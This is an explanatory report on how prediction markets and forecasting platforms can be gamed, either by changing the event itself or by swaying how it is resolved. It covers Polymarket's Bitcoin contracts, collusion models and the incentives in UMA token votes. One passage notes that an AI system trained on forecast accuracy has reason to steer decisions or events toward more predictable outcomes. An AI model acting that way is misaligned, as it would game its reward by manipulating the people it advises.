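# Manipulating the event versus manipulating its resolution

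## How bets and forecasts are settled, and the two ways to game them

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as an election, a court ruling or the price of Bitcoin at a given hour. Forecasting platforms pose the same kind of question, but participants state probabilities instead of trading, and the platform scores them once the answer is known. Combined monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket, two leading prediction markets, grew from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, according to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026). A person with money or a score at stake can try to come out ahead without forecasting well, either by influencing the event itself or by influencing the official decision about how it turned out.

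### From event to payout

In an invented example, people bet on or forecast whether the Millbrook Bridge, which contractors have closed for repairs, will reopen to cars by 30 June. The *event* is what happens on the bridge by that date, whether it reopens or stays closed. The event leaves evidence, such as a notice on the county's website, photographs and a story in the local paper. Somebody then looks at the evidence and officially declares the answer to be Yes or No. That decision is the *resolution*, and it determines the payouts and scores.

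On a market, the question is traded as an event contract. A Yes contract on the bridge pays $1 if the question resolves Yes and $0 otherwise, and a No contract pays the reverse. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, a law firm's guide, gives the example of a contract on whether more than 8 inches of snow will fall in New York City on a certain day. If a buyer pays $0.75 and 10 inches fall, the buyer collects the fixed $1. The $0.75 price is also the traders' rough estimate of the probability, 75%.

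"Reopen" could mean opening a single lane, or a lane for buses. The *resolution criteria* are the written rules meant to settle such points in advance. For the bridge, they might require at least one lane in each direction to be open to private cars before midnight on 30 June, and name the county's website as the source. The *resolver* is the person, committee, token vote, data feed or AI model that applies these rules. On Kalshi the resolver is the operator, as Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, while a contract on an asset price can be resolved by an automatic feed. Polymarket relies on outsiders, through a blockchain protocol called UMA. According to *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a proposer reports the outcome, any participant may dispute the report during a challenge window, and holders of the UMA token vote on disputed cases. The proposer and the challenger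 each post a bond, typically $750. The protocol is called an *optimistic oracle* because a proposal stands unless somebody posts a bond to dispute it.

Nearly all proposals stand. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) found formal disputes in 1,634 of 529,408 Polymarket markets, or 0.31%, but those markets carried 8.6% of the money traded in the sample. The dispute rate varied with the source of the answer, from 0.08% for markets that used a price feed on the blockchain to 0.66% where the market's own description was the only guide and 1.01% where the researchers could identify no source. These rates don't measure manipulation, because honest traders also dispute proposals and a crooked ruling that nobody contests doesn't appear in the figures. Traders are paid according to the ruling, which is a separate step from the event, and *Unravelling the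 Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that the ruling can differ from what actually happened.

A forecasting platform follows the same chain and ends with a score. The *Brier loss* is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for Yes and 0 for No. A lower loss is better. A forecaster who gave the bridge question a probability of 0.3 gets a loss of 0.09 if it resolves No and 0.49 if it resolves Yes.

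Squaring the difference makes the Brier loss a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, provided that the report does not affect the event. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) works through the case of somebody who believes that an event has a 0.6 chance. Reporting 0.6 gives an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and every other report gives a larger one. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead, reporting 0.6 would give an expected penalty of 0.48 and reporting 0.65 would give 0.47, so forecasters could lower their expected penalty by exaggerating.

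### Two kinds of manipulation, and two things that resemble them

*Event manipulation* is acting to change whether the event happens, in order to gain from a bet or a score. Someone who holds No contracts on the bridge might pay a supplier to deliver the steel in July. The act need not be shady. A holder of Yes contracts who pays for a night shift also changes the event, and the town gets its bridge sooner. Researchers worry about the harmful cases. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) observed that a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product release may give someone a reason to sabotage the release.

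*Resolution manipulation* means trying to change how the resolver classifies the outcome, without changing the event. Suppose 30 June passes with the barriers still up. A holder of Yes contracts could bribe the resolver, buy votes if token holders decide the resolution, or press for a ruling that the mayor's ceremonial drive across the bridge counted as a reopening.

*Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (Nechepurenko, 2026) separates four kinds of conduct that people often lump together: outcome manipulation, resolution manipulation, market-price manipulation, and informed trading. Its "outcome manipulation" is what this report calls event manipulation. Its "resolution manipulation" is somewhat broader than the term used here, since it also includes delaying the resolution process or exploiting it strategically.

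Market-price manipulation changes a quoted price without changing the event or its valid resolution. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes how an outfit called Delphi Analytica released a poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the PredictIt market, the contract on her re-election fell from $0.78 to as low as $0.63 and finished the day at $0.70. Delphi Analytica denied that it had meant to move the market. Anyone who bought at $0.63 and sold at $0.70 would have made seven cents a contract, regardless of who won the election.

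Informed trading exploits knowledge that the price does not yet reflect. *The Challenges Of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* (Ledgerwood, Li and Orlov, 2026) discusses a suspected case on Polymarket, where a bet of more than $30,000 that Nicolás Maduro would leave office, placed hours before his capture, returned over $400,000. The trade may well have been unlawful, but it was neither of the two kinds of manipulation, because even if the trader knew what was coming, that knowledge did not change the capture or the ruling on it.

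A working test sorts these cases. Would a fully informed, honest resolver have given the same answer had the person not acted? If the answer would have been different, the person changed the event. If it would have been the same, the next thing to check is the actual ruling: where the person's act has pulled it away from the honest answer, that is resolution manipulation, and where the ruling is unaffected the act was neither. Applied to the bridge:

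| Act | Honest answer without the act | Honest answer with the act | Actual ruling | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying the supplier to hold back the steel | Yes | No | No | Event manipulation |
| Buying votes after the bridge has stayed closed | No | No | Yes | Resolution manipulation |
| Spreading a false rumour of delay, buying Yes cheaply and selling when the price recovers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither (market price) |
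| Buying Yes after overhearing that the work is done | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither (informed trading) |

The words "fully informed" are there because an honest resolver can still get the answer wrong when someone has doctored the record it relies on (measurement tampering). One person can also use several channels at once. For example, a foreman who plans a delay and buys No contracts beforehand is both manipulating the event and trading on private information, namely his own plan.

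Writers in this field use terms loosely, so the test is useful for reading their work. Dai and colleagues write of "settlement manipulation" when traders who hold a contract on Bitcoin's price push that price in the last seconds before the contract closes. Despite the name, this is event manipulation, because an honest resolver would report the price that the push produced and would have reported a different one without it. Ledgerwood and colleagues count the fraudulent use of inside information to change an outcome as "insider trading", which most readers would take to mean something else.

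### Honest disagreement over the wording

The test assumes that an honest resolver would reach a single answer, but some questions do not have one. At the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, the organisers declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, and *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* points out that the market's framework allowed only one outcome to count as true. Some traders would therefore lose a bet they had arguably won, even though no one had cheated.

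In a better-known case, people traded over $200 million on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit in public between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) report in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* that some participants called this a suit, others objected that it had no tie or was not a matching set, and the token vote ended in No. Losing traders complained of centralised control and subjective interpretation, while UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur rejected the claims of manipulation. The counterfactual test cannot settle their disagreement, because an honest resolver could have ruled either way on the jacket. The settlement protocol proposed by Liu and colleagues has the same limit. It fines voters for wrong answers, and they concede that a fine makes no sense when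 the question has no unique right answer.

Most disputes are more routine than this. Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 UMA votes and found that 53.93% ended in the verdict "too early", meaning that someone had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one. They treat these as benign, and a premature proposal alone gives no reason to think otherwise. Hard-to-read rules do seem to lead to more disputes. Mahrous and Di Pietro found that each additional school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute, though difficult subjects may explain both. Wen and colleagues found that language models given only the rule text could hardly predict which markets would be disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues attribute most disputes to shifting facts, conflicting reports and slow official confirmation.

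When the rules allow two defensible readings, arguing for the one that pays is advocacy, which is more or less expected in a procedure of bonds and votes. It probably becomes manipulation when someone goes beyond evidence and argument to use bribes, threats or forged documents, which can work whatever the evidence is. A trader who holds many UMA tokens and votes for his own bet is harder to classify. If the question has a right answer and he votes against it, he is manipulating the resolution. If it has no right answer, others can show that he had a conflict of interest but not that his vote was wrong.

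### When manipulation pays

Nechepurenko writes the net value of influencing an event as

V = NΔq − K − D − X

Manipulation pays when NΔq is greater than K + D + X. N is the number of contracts held, each of which pays $1 if it wins, and Δq is how much the act changes the probability of winning. K is the direct cost of the act, such as a bribe or a night's wages. D is the expected cost of detection and punishment, and X is the cost of trading, including the rise in price that a large buyer causes. The formula also applies to rulings if Δq is the change in the probability of a favourable resolution.

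In an example from Ledgerwood and colleagues, a basketball player's team pays him $50,000 if he scores 20 points or more, and he buys a contract that pays out if he falls short. If the contract pays less than $50,000, it works as insurance, and he still does better by scoring. At exactly $50,000, he has no financial reason to prefer either outcome. Above that, he gains by missing shots. His lost bonus is K, and he can bring Δq close to 1 on his own, so whether he gains by missing depends on N, the size of his position.

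In May, Yes contracts on the bridge reopening trade at $0.10, implying a 10% chance, and a trader buys 10,000 of them for $1,000. She then pays for extra crews, which raises the chance to 60%. Each contract gains $0.50 in expected value, so her position rises from $1,000 to $6,000, a gain of $5,000 before costs. If the crews cost $4,000, she comes out ahead on average, ignoring other costs. If they cost $6,000, she does not, unless she holds more than 12,000 contracts. A larger position spreads the fixed cost of the act over more contracts, which is why Nechepurenko finds that borrowed money can make an unprofitable scheme profitable. The effect has limits because sellers may not offer that many contracts at $0.10, a bigger position is easier to notice, and a venue can cap what one trader may hold.

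Resolution manipulation becomes attractive in early July, when the bridge is still closed, everyone knows it, and Yes contracts are nearly worthless. Liu and colleagues describe an attack in which a trader buys the losing side for almost nothing, then tries to get the market settled in its favour. If a trader buys 100,000 Yes contracts at $0.02 each, for $2,000, and has a 10% chance of changing the ruling, the expected payout is 100,000 × 0.10 = $10,000. The $2,000 counts as a cost of the manipulation because the contracts would pay nothing without it, whereas the buyer in May paid a fair price for a real chance of winning. That leaves $8,000 to cover the bribe or the votes and the risk of punishment. The trader loses the stake nine times out of ten, but even a 2% chance of success would be enough to recover it on average.

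The difference between $5,000 and $8,000 comes from the invented inputs, so it is not evidence about which kind is easier. In practice, that depends on how large K, D and Δq are for real events and resolvers. Nechepurenko does not estimate them, arguing that invented cost figures are no basis for ranking types of event.

### A forecaster with a score instead of a stake

A bettor who holds Yes contracts wants Yes. A forecaster under the Brier loss has a stranger incentive. Let q be the probability that the question resolves Yes, and suppose the forecaster knows q and reports it honestly. With probability q the loss is (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − q it is q². Sempere and Lawsen work out the expectation:

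q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q)

The expected loss from an honest report is zero when q is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when q is 0.5. Honest reporting is still best for any given q, but Sempere and Lawsen conclude that a forecaster who cares about a low average loss should skip the uncertain questions. A forecaster who can influence events can also make an uncertain question certain, which lowers the expected loss by up to 0.25 per question, whether the answer becomes Yes or No.

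The extra crews on the bridge raised the chance of reopening from 0.10 to 0.60, which was worth $5,000 to the bettor. For the honest forecaster, the same change increases the expected loss from 0.09 to 0.24. The forecaster would benefit only if the chance rose above 0.90, and would find it simpler to make sure that the bridge stays shut. Hudson, in *Joint Scoring Rules*, identifies the same incentive in an expert adviser that optimises for predictive accuracy, which has reason to steer a decision-maker towards more predictable actions, whatever the decision-maker would have preferred. How much a difference of 0.25 in the score matters depends on what the score determines, which may be a prize, a place in a ranking or, for an AI system in training, the reward.

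The ceiling of 0.25 assumes that the forecaster can still adjust the forecast to fit the influence. Once the forecast is final, their position looks much more like a bet. A forecaster who gave the bridge a probability of 0.9 loses 0.81 if the question resolves No and 0.01 if it resolves Yes. If the barriers are still up on 1 July, getting the question resolved Yes anyway would save that forecaster 0.80.

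## The case that changing the event is easier

On 1 July, the barriers are still up on the Millbrook Bridge, so anyone who wants the question to resolve Yes has to get the resolver to accept a false answer. In June, the same person could have paid for a night shift. If the crews had then finished in time, there would have been cars on the bridge and the resolver would have correctly answered Yes.

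Manipulating the event is arguably easier because many of the events people bet on are small enough for one person to cause or prevent at little cost. Once the event has happened, an honest reading of the evidence produces the payout the manipulator wanted, so there is no need to bribe or mislead anyone who judges the outcome. The losers also have no grounds for appeal. A trader who disputes a Yes on the reopened bridge loses the bond, because the bridge is open. If the bridge were still closed and the manipulator had paid for a Yes resolution, the trader could show photographs as evidence.

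A better resolver does not prevent manipulation of the event itself. Nechepurenko observes that strong bonds in the resolution process cannot stop an athlete from influencing a match. To catch the athlete, an investigator needs records from outside the market, such as integrity alerts, communications and links between traders and players. The investigator also has to establish a motive, since a goalkeeper who lets in an easy goal may simply have played badly. Venues can ban insiders from trading and courts can punish them, but the resolution is still correct.

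### Questions that one person can decide

The Los Angeles Times article *World Cup 2026 mints big prediction winners and million-dollar losers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Polymarket users could bet on whether President Donald Trump would attend the World Cup final, with the odds at 87% for Yes. That implies a price of about $0.13 for a No contract, which would pay $1 if he stayed away. Trump could decide the outcome by changing his plans, and a few members of his staff could perhaps decide it for him. The article does not suggest that any of them traded. But if one of them had bought No contracts and then made sure he stayed away, that person would have collected more than seven dollars for each dollar staked, and the resolver would only have had to check whether Trump was in the stadium.

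Chakraborty and Das's *Trading On A Rigged Game* gives more ordinary examples. A congressional staffer can influence a key vote, a referee or player can influence a match, and a software engineer can delay or speed up a product's release. Sometimes these people are well informed because they have this power. A market that excluded everyone able to affect the release date would also exclude the people who know most about it.

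Preventing an event is often easier than causing it. A product ships on time only if every team does its part, so one engineer who finds a reason for another week of tests can delay it. A bettor can exploit this by buying No contracts. A forecaster scored with the Brier loss can exploit it too, because they gain from making the outcome more certain in either direction.

### Traders who also decide the outcome

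Chakraborty and Das built a game to find out when such people would act honestly. It has two players, Alice and Bob, each with a private signal of 0 or 1. The signal might stand for whether that player can finish their share of a software release on time.

In the first stage they trade. The price starts at 0.5, Alice moves it to any figure, and Bob may then move it again. There is a known probability that Bob does not trade. In the second stage each player casts a "vote" of 0 or 1, which represents any act that helps to decide the outcome, such as doing one's share of the work or neglecting it. The outcome is the average of the two votes, so it can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Alice always votes for whatever pays her most. Bob does the same if he has traded, and otherwise votes according to his signal.

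The market pays each trader for improving on the price that he or she found. In the version based on the Brier loss, a trader who moves the price from *a* to *b* earns

(v − a)² − (v − b)²

where *v* is the final outcome. If Alice raises the price above 0.5, she does better by voting 1, whatever Bob does, because her payoff rises with the outcome. Bob can therefore read her vote from her price.

Suppose Alice has moved the price to *p*, somewhere above 0.5. If Bob also votes 1, the outcome is 1, so he moves the price to 1 and earns (1 − p)². If he votes 0, the outcome is 0.5, so he moves the price back to 0.5 and earns (p − 0.5)². The two profits are equal when p is 0.75. Bob gains more by joining Alice if p is lower, and more by voting against her if it is higher. If she moved the price to 0.9, he would earn 0.16 by opposing her and only 0.01 by joining, and she would lose 0.16. So she stops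 at 0.75, where he is willing to join her, and both vote 1. Alice earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875, which is three quarters of the total profit, and Bob earns 0.0625. The party that funds the market pays them both.

They colluded without exchanging a word, since Bob could learn all he needed from the price. His private signal did not affect the outcome, and hers affected it only by helping her choose whether to rig it towards 1 or 0.

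The collusion depends on how likely Bob is to trade. If he stays out, he votes honestly, and his vote may go against Alice's position. Chakraborty and Das found that when Bob is very unlikely to trade, Alice does best by setting the price at her honest estimate of the outcome, which makes the price informative again. Once his chance of trading passes a threshold, which can be low, she does best by inviting him to collude. Under the Brier-based rule, if Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's signal is 1, she invites collusion unless the chance that he stays out exceeds about 95%. In one of their examples with a logarithmic scoring rule, where she has almost no idea of Bob's signal, that cutoff is 83%.

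This result comes from a game in which two people completely control the outcome and have nothing else at stake. Players face no penalty for voting against their signals. The engineer who lets the release slip loses no bonus and doesn't risk dismissal, so the usual deterrents to manipulation are absent. The game therefore shows how strong the temptation is without those deterrents, but it doesn't estimate how often people give in.

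Chakraborty and Das's game is also less one-sided as evidence than it looks, because the same mathematics covers manipulating the event and manipulating its resolution. They mention a real setting of each kind that resembles the game. In an earlier experiment, students traded on the share of favourable ratings that students would give to their instructors, so the votes were the event. On Augur, a decentralised prediction market, people called reporters vote to decide the ruling on what happened, and they may also hold bets on it. The case that changing the event is easier must therefore also rest on the claims that real events with one or two deciders are common and that interfering with them is cheap.

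### Optimists and pessimists in the same company

Alice and Bob can agree on an outcome because they make their money from whoever funds the market, whereas traders who bet against each other cannot. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) analyses a company whose employees bet on whether a project will meet its deadline and can each help the project along or hold it back.

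In their model, employees begin with different opinions about the project. Each also has some private information, and all of them learn from the price. Each then chooses a bet and an amount of interference *m*, which is positive for help and negative for sabotage. An employee's final probability π that the project succeeds follows from

log(π / (1 − π)) = log(q / (1 − q)) + information + sum of everyone's m

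where q is the probability that the employee started with. Interference thus multiplies the odds of success, and it does so equally in everybody's eyes. It has a cost c(m) that rises faster and faster, and help costs as much as an equal amount of sabotage. To keep the algebra manageable, Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that employees are averse to risk, to a degree that does not depend on their wealth, and that they take the market price as given.

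An employee who holds a net bet on success helps, and one who holds a net bet on failure sabotages. How hard each of them tries follows from a condition that simplifies to

c′(m) = (π − p) / A

The left side is the cost of a little more interference. The right side is the gap between the employee's own probability and the price p, divided by A, the employee's aversion to risk. People who disagree strongly with the market make bigger bets and so have more reason to interfere.

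For example, suppose two employees are equally risk-averse, but one gives the project a 1 in 3 chance of success and the other a 1 in 9 chance. The price in the model is then 0.20, which is 0.13 below the optimist's estimate and 0.09 above the pessimist's. If the cost of interference grows with its square, the optimist interferes 1.5 times as much as the pessimist. Two thirds of the optimist's effort cancels the pessimist's, and the remaining third raises the project's chance of success.

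The optimist tries harder because the same proportional change in odds changes the probability more in the middle of the scale. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 1 in 3 to 1 in 2, a rise of 17 percentage points, while halving the odds lowers 1 in 9 to 1 in 17, a fall of only 5 points. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that, for two traders who are equally averse to risk, the net interference favours success when the price is below 0.5 and failure when it is above 0.5, and that the two efforts cancel at exactly 0.5.

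Opposing bets thus make event manipulation less effective, and expensive for everyone who engages in it. But the efforts cancel only if people on both sides can influence the event. If only one engineer can delay the release, colleagues who bet on an early date can do little about it. The model also leaves out detection and punishment, and Ottaviani and Sørensen describe its assumption that traders take the price as given as perhaps unrealistic. They left it to others to measure how much manipulation occurs. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) study prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, and count traders with ulterior motives among the problems such markets face.

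### The five-minute Bitcoin contract

The most complete measurement of event manipulation comes from a market where it should be hard. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at or above its price at the start. A new window opens every five minutes, day and night. At first, the contract compared single readings from Chainlink, a data service that combines prices from many exchanges.

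In the median window, people traded about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Chainlink combines prices from many exchanges, but a push on Binance alone soon shows up in the combined price because traders who exploit price gaps keep the exchanges within a few hundredths of a percent of one another. Even in this much larger market, the push can be small, because Bitcoin's price moves by only 0.066% in the median window.

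In Dai and colleagues' model of the scheme, a trader buys the Up contract and waits until the last few seconds. If Bitcoin has risen by then, she does nothing, since the contract will pay anyway. If it is slightly below its starting price, she buys Bitcoin to push it above that price. Suppose, as an invented example, that she buys $1 million of Bitcoin and sells it a little later for 0.03% less, losing $300 before trading fees. If she holds 10,000 contracts bought at $0.10 each, and her purchase makes them pay $1 each, she gains $9,000 on them.

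She cannot push the price every time. The more often she does, the less weight dealers on the Bitcoin exchange give to late purchases, and the less each purchase moves the price. This also hurts ordinary bettors, because dealers give less weight to honest late purchases too, so Bitcoin recovers less often from an early fall. In an example from Dai and colleagues, an ordinary buyer pays $0.50 for an Up contract whose chance of paying has dropped from 50% to 47%.

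#### What changed when the contract launched

Polymarket launched five-minute Bitcoin contracts on 12 February, which gave Dai and colleagues a natural experiment. They compared trading on Binance in the eight weeks after the launch with trading from July to early October 2025, before Polymarket offered any of the short Bitcoin contracts in the study. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of the window, measured relative to the rest of the window, was about 50% larger than in the earlier period. Bitcoin's price also moved more in those seconds, and about a tenth of the movement reversed in the next ten.

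Something else might have changed on Binance during those months, so they also looked at which windows the extra orders came in. In about 6% of windows, the market still priced the Up side between $0.40 and $0.60 ten seconds before the end, so a small push could decide the result. The jump in orders was 3.9 times as large in those windows as in the others, and about a quarter of the price movement reversed. A trader reacting to news about Bitcoin would have no reason to prefer those windows, and the effect of real news should last longer than ten seconds.

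Dai and colleagues then picked out the 10% of windows, about 1,600, whose orders in the last ten seconds were most lopsided for that window, and treated these as manipulated. They fell disproportionately at night and on weekends, when a given sum moves the price further. A side that the market gave at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the end lost 1% of the time in ordinary windows and 34% of the time in windows with a large push against it.

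The 34% figure describes 304 of roughly 16,000 windows. The gap between 34% and 1% probably overstates the effect of the pushes, because bursts of selling also occur when Bitcoin is falling for ordinary reasons, and some of those upsets would have happened without a manipulator.

#### Who gained, and whether they were hedging

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so the researchers could calculate each wallet's profit. They labelled a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five of the manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. Together, these wallets gained $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and roughly broke even in the rest. Retail traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated windows, and professional market makers lost $0.6 million.

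These figures are weaker evidence than the order flow. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the 821 wallets for having won, and a group that was merely lucky in some windows would also look average in the others. The Binance records do not identify traders, so nobody has matched a wallet that held the contract to an account that pushed the price.

The main innocent explanation is hedging. A dealer who has sold many Up contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can protect himself by buying Bitcoin. This buying might unintentionally push the price over the line. Dai and colleagues give two arguments against this explanation. First, when one side is already almost certain to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price barely affects the contract's value, so the dealer has almost nothing to hedge, yet late pushes often overturn the result in those windows. Second, dealers built up their exposure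 steadily over the five minutes, while net buying on Binance was close to zero until well into the window and then arrived in a burst at the end. Only the second argument applies to near-even windows, where a dealer does have something to hedge.

#### A longer window and an averaged price

Polymarket had been running a fifteen-minute version of the contract, settled by the same rule, since October 2025. It was the most heavily traded of these contracts before the five-minute launch. When it settled, last-second orders jumped by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on Bitcoin's price and no reversal afterwards. Over fifteen minutes the price has more time to drift from its starting point, so fewer windows end close enough to that point for a push to change the outcome.

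In August 2026 Polymarket changed the rule. From 14 August the five-minute contract settled on Bitcoin's average price over 60 seconds, after a week with a 30-second average. A push that lasts ten seconds moves a 60-second average by only a sixth as much as it moves a single reading. Dai and colleagues compared 79 days on either side of the change with the original eight weeks:

| | 12 Feb – 8 Apr | 20 May – 6 Aug | 14 Aug – 31 Oct |
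|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement price | Single reading | Single reading | 60-second average |
| Jump in last-ten-second orders over the level before the launch | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| Jump in near-even windows compared with the others | 3.9 times | 3.3 times | No detectable difference |
| Sides rated 90% or higher that lost when a large push ran against them | 34% | 27% | 2.5% |
| Such sides that lost in normal windows | 1.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

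The manipulators' profits also nearly disappeared. The researchers applied the same test to the 79 days before the change and labelled 921 wallets as manipulators. Those wallets had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows before the change, but made only $8,000 in the 79 days after it.

The change in the near-even windows is the most persuasive of these. Averaging would reduce upsets even if every trader were honest, because it also blunts ordinary late movements, and past winners tend to stop winning if they won partly by luck. But traders could still buy Bitcoin in the last ten seconds under the new rule. It only removed the reward for doing so in the windows where the result was in doubt, and the extra orders disappeared there. Traders did not simply spread their pushes over the whole minute, either. Dai and colleagues found some extra orders earlier in the minute, but these were not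 concentrated in the near-even windows, where both manipulators and hedging dealers would have had most reason to trade. Publicity may have contributed to the decline, since Bloomberg had reported the first version of the study in mid-July.

Despite the study's title, these pushes count as event manipulation, because the feed accurately reported a price that had moved. The contract depended on that price, not on what Bitcoin was truly worth, so it did not matter that the price fell back within seconds. A bettor who lost to a push had no grounds for a dispute. Polymarket responded by basing the contract on an average price, which is harder to move, rather than by making the resolver more accurate.

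### Large events and small questions

This argument does not carry over to a national election. Changing the result would usually mean changing thousands of votes, which is far harder than giving up one night's wages or missing one shot, the examples that make event manipulation look easy. So many people would have to take part that somebody would probably talk. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) excludes large elections because each person's effect on the outcome is too small. In the paper's game, Alice and Bob fully control the outcome if nobody else votes, but if 98 honest people also vote and the outcome is the average of all 100 votes, the two of them can move it by at most 2 percentage points.

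Large events also attract large bets, which can pay for more interference. The Los Angeles Times reports that one Polymarket user lost nearly $9 million betting on Belgium to beat Egypt. A bet that size could pay for a serious attempt to corrupt a player, though it would hardly be enough to swing an election.

However, elections are a small part of what people bet on and forecast. The five-minute Bitcoin contract alone produces 288 questions a day. Mahrous and Di Pietro examined more than half a million Polymarket markets for disputes, and most of these cannot have been about events on the scale of a national election. Platforms also list questions about attendance, release dates and the conduct of particular people, where one person may be enough to change the outcome.

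A large subject also doesn't guarantee that a question is hard to influence. Bitcoin is a far bigger market than the contracts written on it, but bettors could still decide some of those contracts, because the price only had to be on one side of a line at one moment and was often very close to it. The same might be true of a question on whether turnout in one small town will pass 60%, even if nobody could affect the national result. The difficulty depends on how much money or effort it takes to move the outcome across the line from where it would otherwise have ended up.

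Small questions are often poor targets for traders because they usually attract little money. If traders will sell only $500 worth of contracts on the Millbrook Bridge, nobody will pay $4,000 for extra crews to win that bet. The Bitcoin contract was unusual because its outcome was cheap to move and it attracted enough trading to make the effort worthwhile, and it offered the chance again every five minutes. On a platform that averages the Brier loss over questions with equal weight, however, the bridge counts as much toward a forecaster's score as a presidential election, so the forecaster can look for the events that are cheapest to influence, regardless of how much anyone has bet on them.

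How widely the reply applies depends on how many listed questions one person could decide, and none of these studies counts them. Many small questions, such as those about rainfall, have outcomes no one can control. Nechepurenko lists what a researcher would have to measure for each type of event, including how many people have access to it, how likely they are to be caught and how large a position the market can absorb. Dai and colleagues have come closest to measuring these things, but only for one type of contract on one platform.

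## The case that changing the resolution is easier

In June 2026, a Polymarket market on an Iran peace deal, with $345 million of trading, was in dispute because an interim agreement might not meet the contract's requirement of a permanent peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Hardly any bettor could have ended or prolonged the conflict, but any of them could try to sway the people who would decide what "permanent" meant.

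A war involves governments and millions of people, but a small group decides how a market on it resolves, using a paragraph of rules and some news reports. Someone who gains influence over that group can use it on every question the group rules on, while someone who manipulates events needs new access for each bet, such as to a goalkeeper for one and a software engineer for another. The ruling also comes after the event, when everyone knows which side has lost and a manipulator can buy its contracts for almost nothing.

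Changing the event has the advantage that the losers have no grounds for appeal. A false ruling gives them strong grounds, but they may have nowhere to appeal. Liu and colleagues point out that when a token vote is final, the winning vote defines the correct answer, and the system has no independent check on it.

### From a proposal to a vote

Polymarket's documentation describes the steps UMA takes to reach a ruling. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, timed many of these steps using blockchain records up to 30 November 2025. Suppose Polymarket lists the Millbrook Bridge question and the barriers are still up on 1 July.

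1. Someone proposes an answer, for example Yes, and posts a bond of typically $750. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the whole bond.
2. For the next two hours, anyone may dispute the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, Yes stands and the market pays out.
3. A first dispute resets the question. The software opens a new request, and someone makes a second proposal. On the contract versions that allow resets, the median wait for that proposal ranged from 5 to 48 minutes.
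4. If someone disputes the second proposal as well, the question goes to the holders of UMA tokens. For 24 to 48 hours, people post evidence and arguments in UMA's channels on Discord, a chat platform.
5. The token holders vote, and each vote counts in proportion to the tokens behind it. They can answer Yes, No, a 50–50 split, or "too early", which sends the question back for a new proposal.

A question that goes through every step takes four to six days. The reset lets someone make a second, better proposal, so a dispute over an obvious mistake need not go to the voters.

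Voters must first stake their tokens by locking them into the voting system. According to *DVM 2.0*, UMA's documentation for that system, at least 5 million tokens must take part, and 65% of all staked tokens must agree on an answer. Otherwise the vote moves to another round, and it can be deleted after four such moves. A holder would therefore need 65% of the stake to force a false ruling alone. A holder with less would need other voters to choose the same answer, and the system's rewards and penalties give them a reason to do so.

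### Voting with the expected majority

The voting software's only information about the bridge is how people voted, so it treats the winning answer as the correct one. Each voter on the losing side forfeits 0.1% of their stake for that vote, as does anyone who stakes tokens and fails to vote. The winners share the forfeited tokens. UMA's documentation calls the losers "wrong", but OpenZeppelin (2022), a firm that audited the code, more literally describes stake moving from minority voters and absentees to majority voters.

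The design relies on a *Schelling point*, an answer that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. UMA expects that answer to usually be the truth. When it is not, the same penalties discourage honest voting.

For instance, a voter has staked 10,000 tokens. She has seen photographs of the barriers and is sure the bridge is closed, but she thinks there is a 70% chance the vote will be Yes. For simplicity, assume that everybody votes and that the losing side will hold a fifth of the tokens. Each loser forfeits 0.1% of their stake, and the winners, who hold four times as many tokens, gain 0.025%. She would therefore lose 10 tokens or gain 2.5.

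- If she votes No, she expects 0.3 × 2.5 − 0.7 × 10 = −6.25 tokens.
- If she votes Yes, she expects 0.7 × 2.5 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.25 tokens.
- If she stays away, she loses 10 tokens for certain.

She does best by voting Yes, however certain she is about the bridge. The photographs matter only insofar as they affect how she expects others to vote. If all the voters expect one another to follow the photographs, each gains by voting No, but if they all expect a Yes, each gains by voting Yes and nobody can profit by being the first to change.

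UMA voters spend 24 hours submitting encrypted votes and another 24 hours revealing them. UMA explains that nobody can see anyone else's choice until the second period starts, so voters can't copy one another. They can still guess how others will vote, because they have just spent a day or two reading one another's arguments and may know how a similar question was resolved last time.

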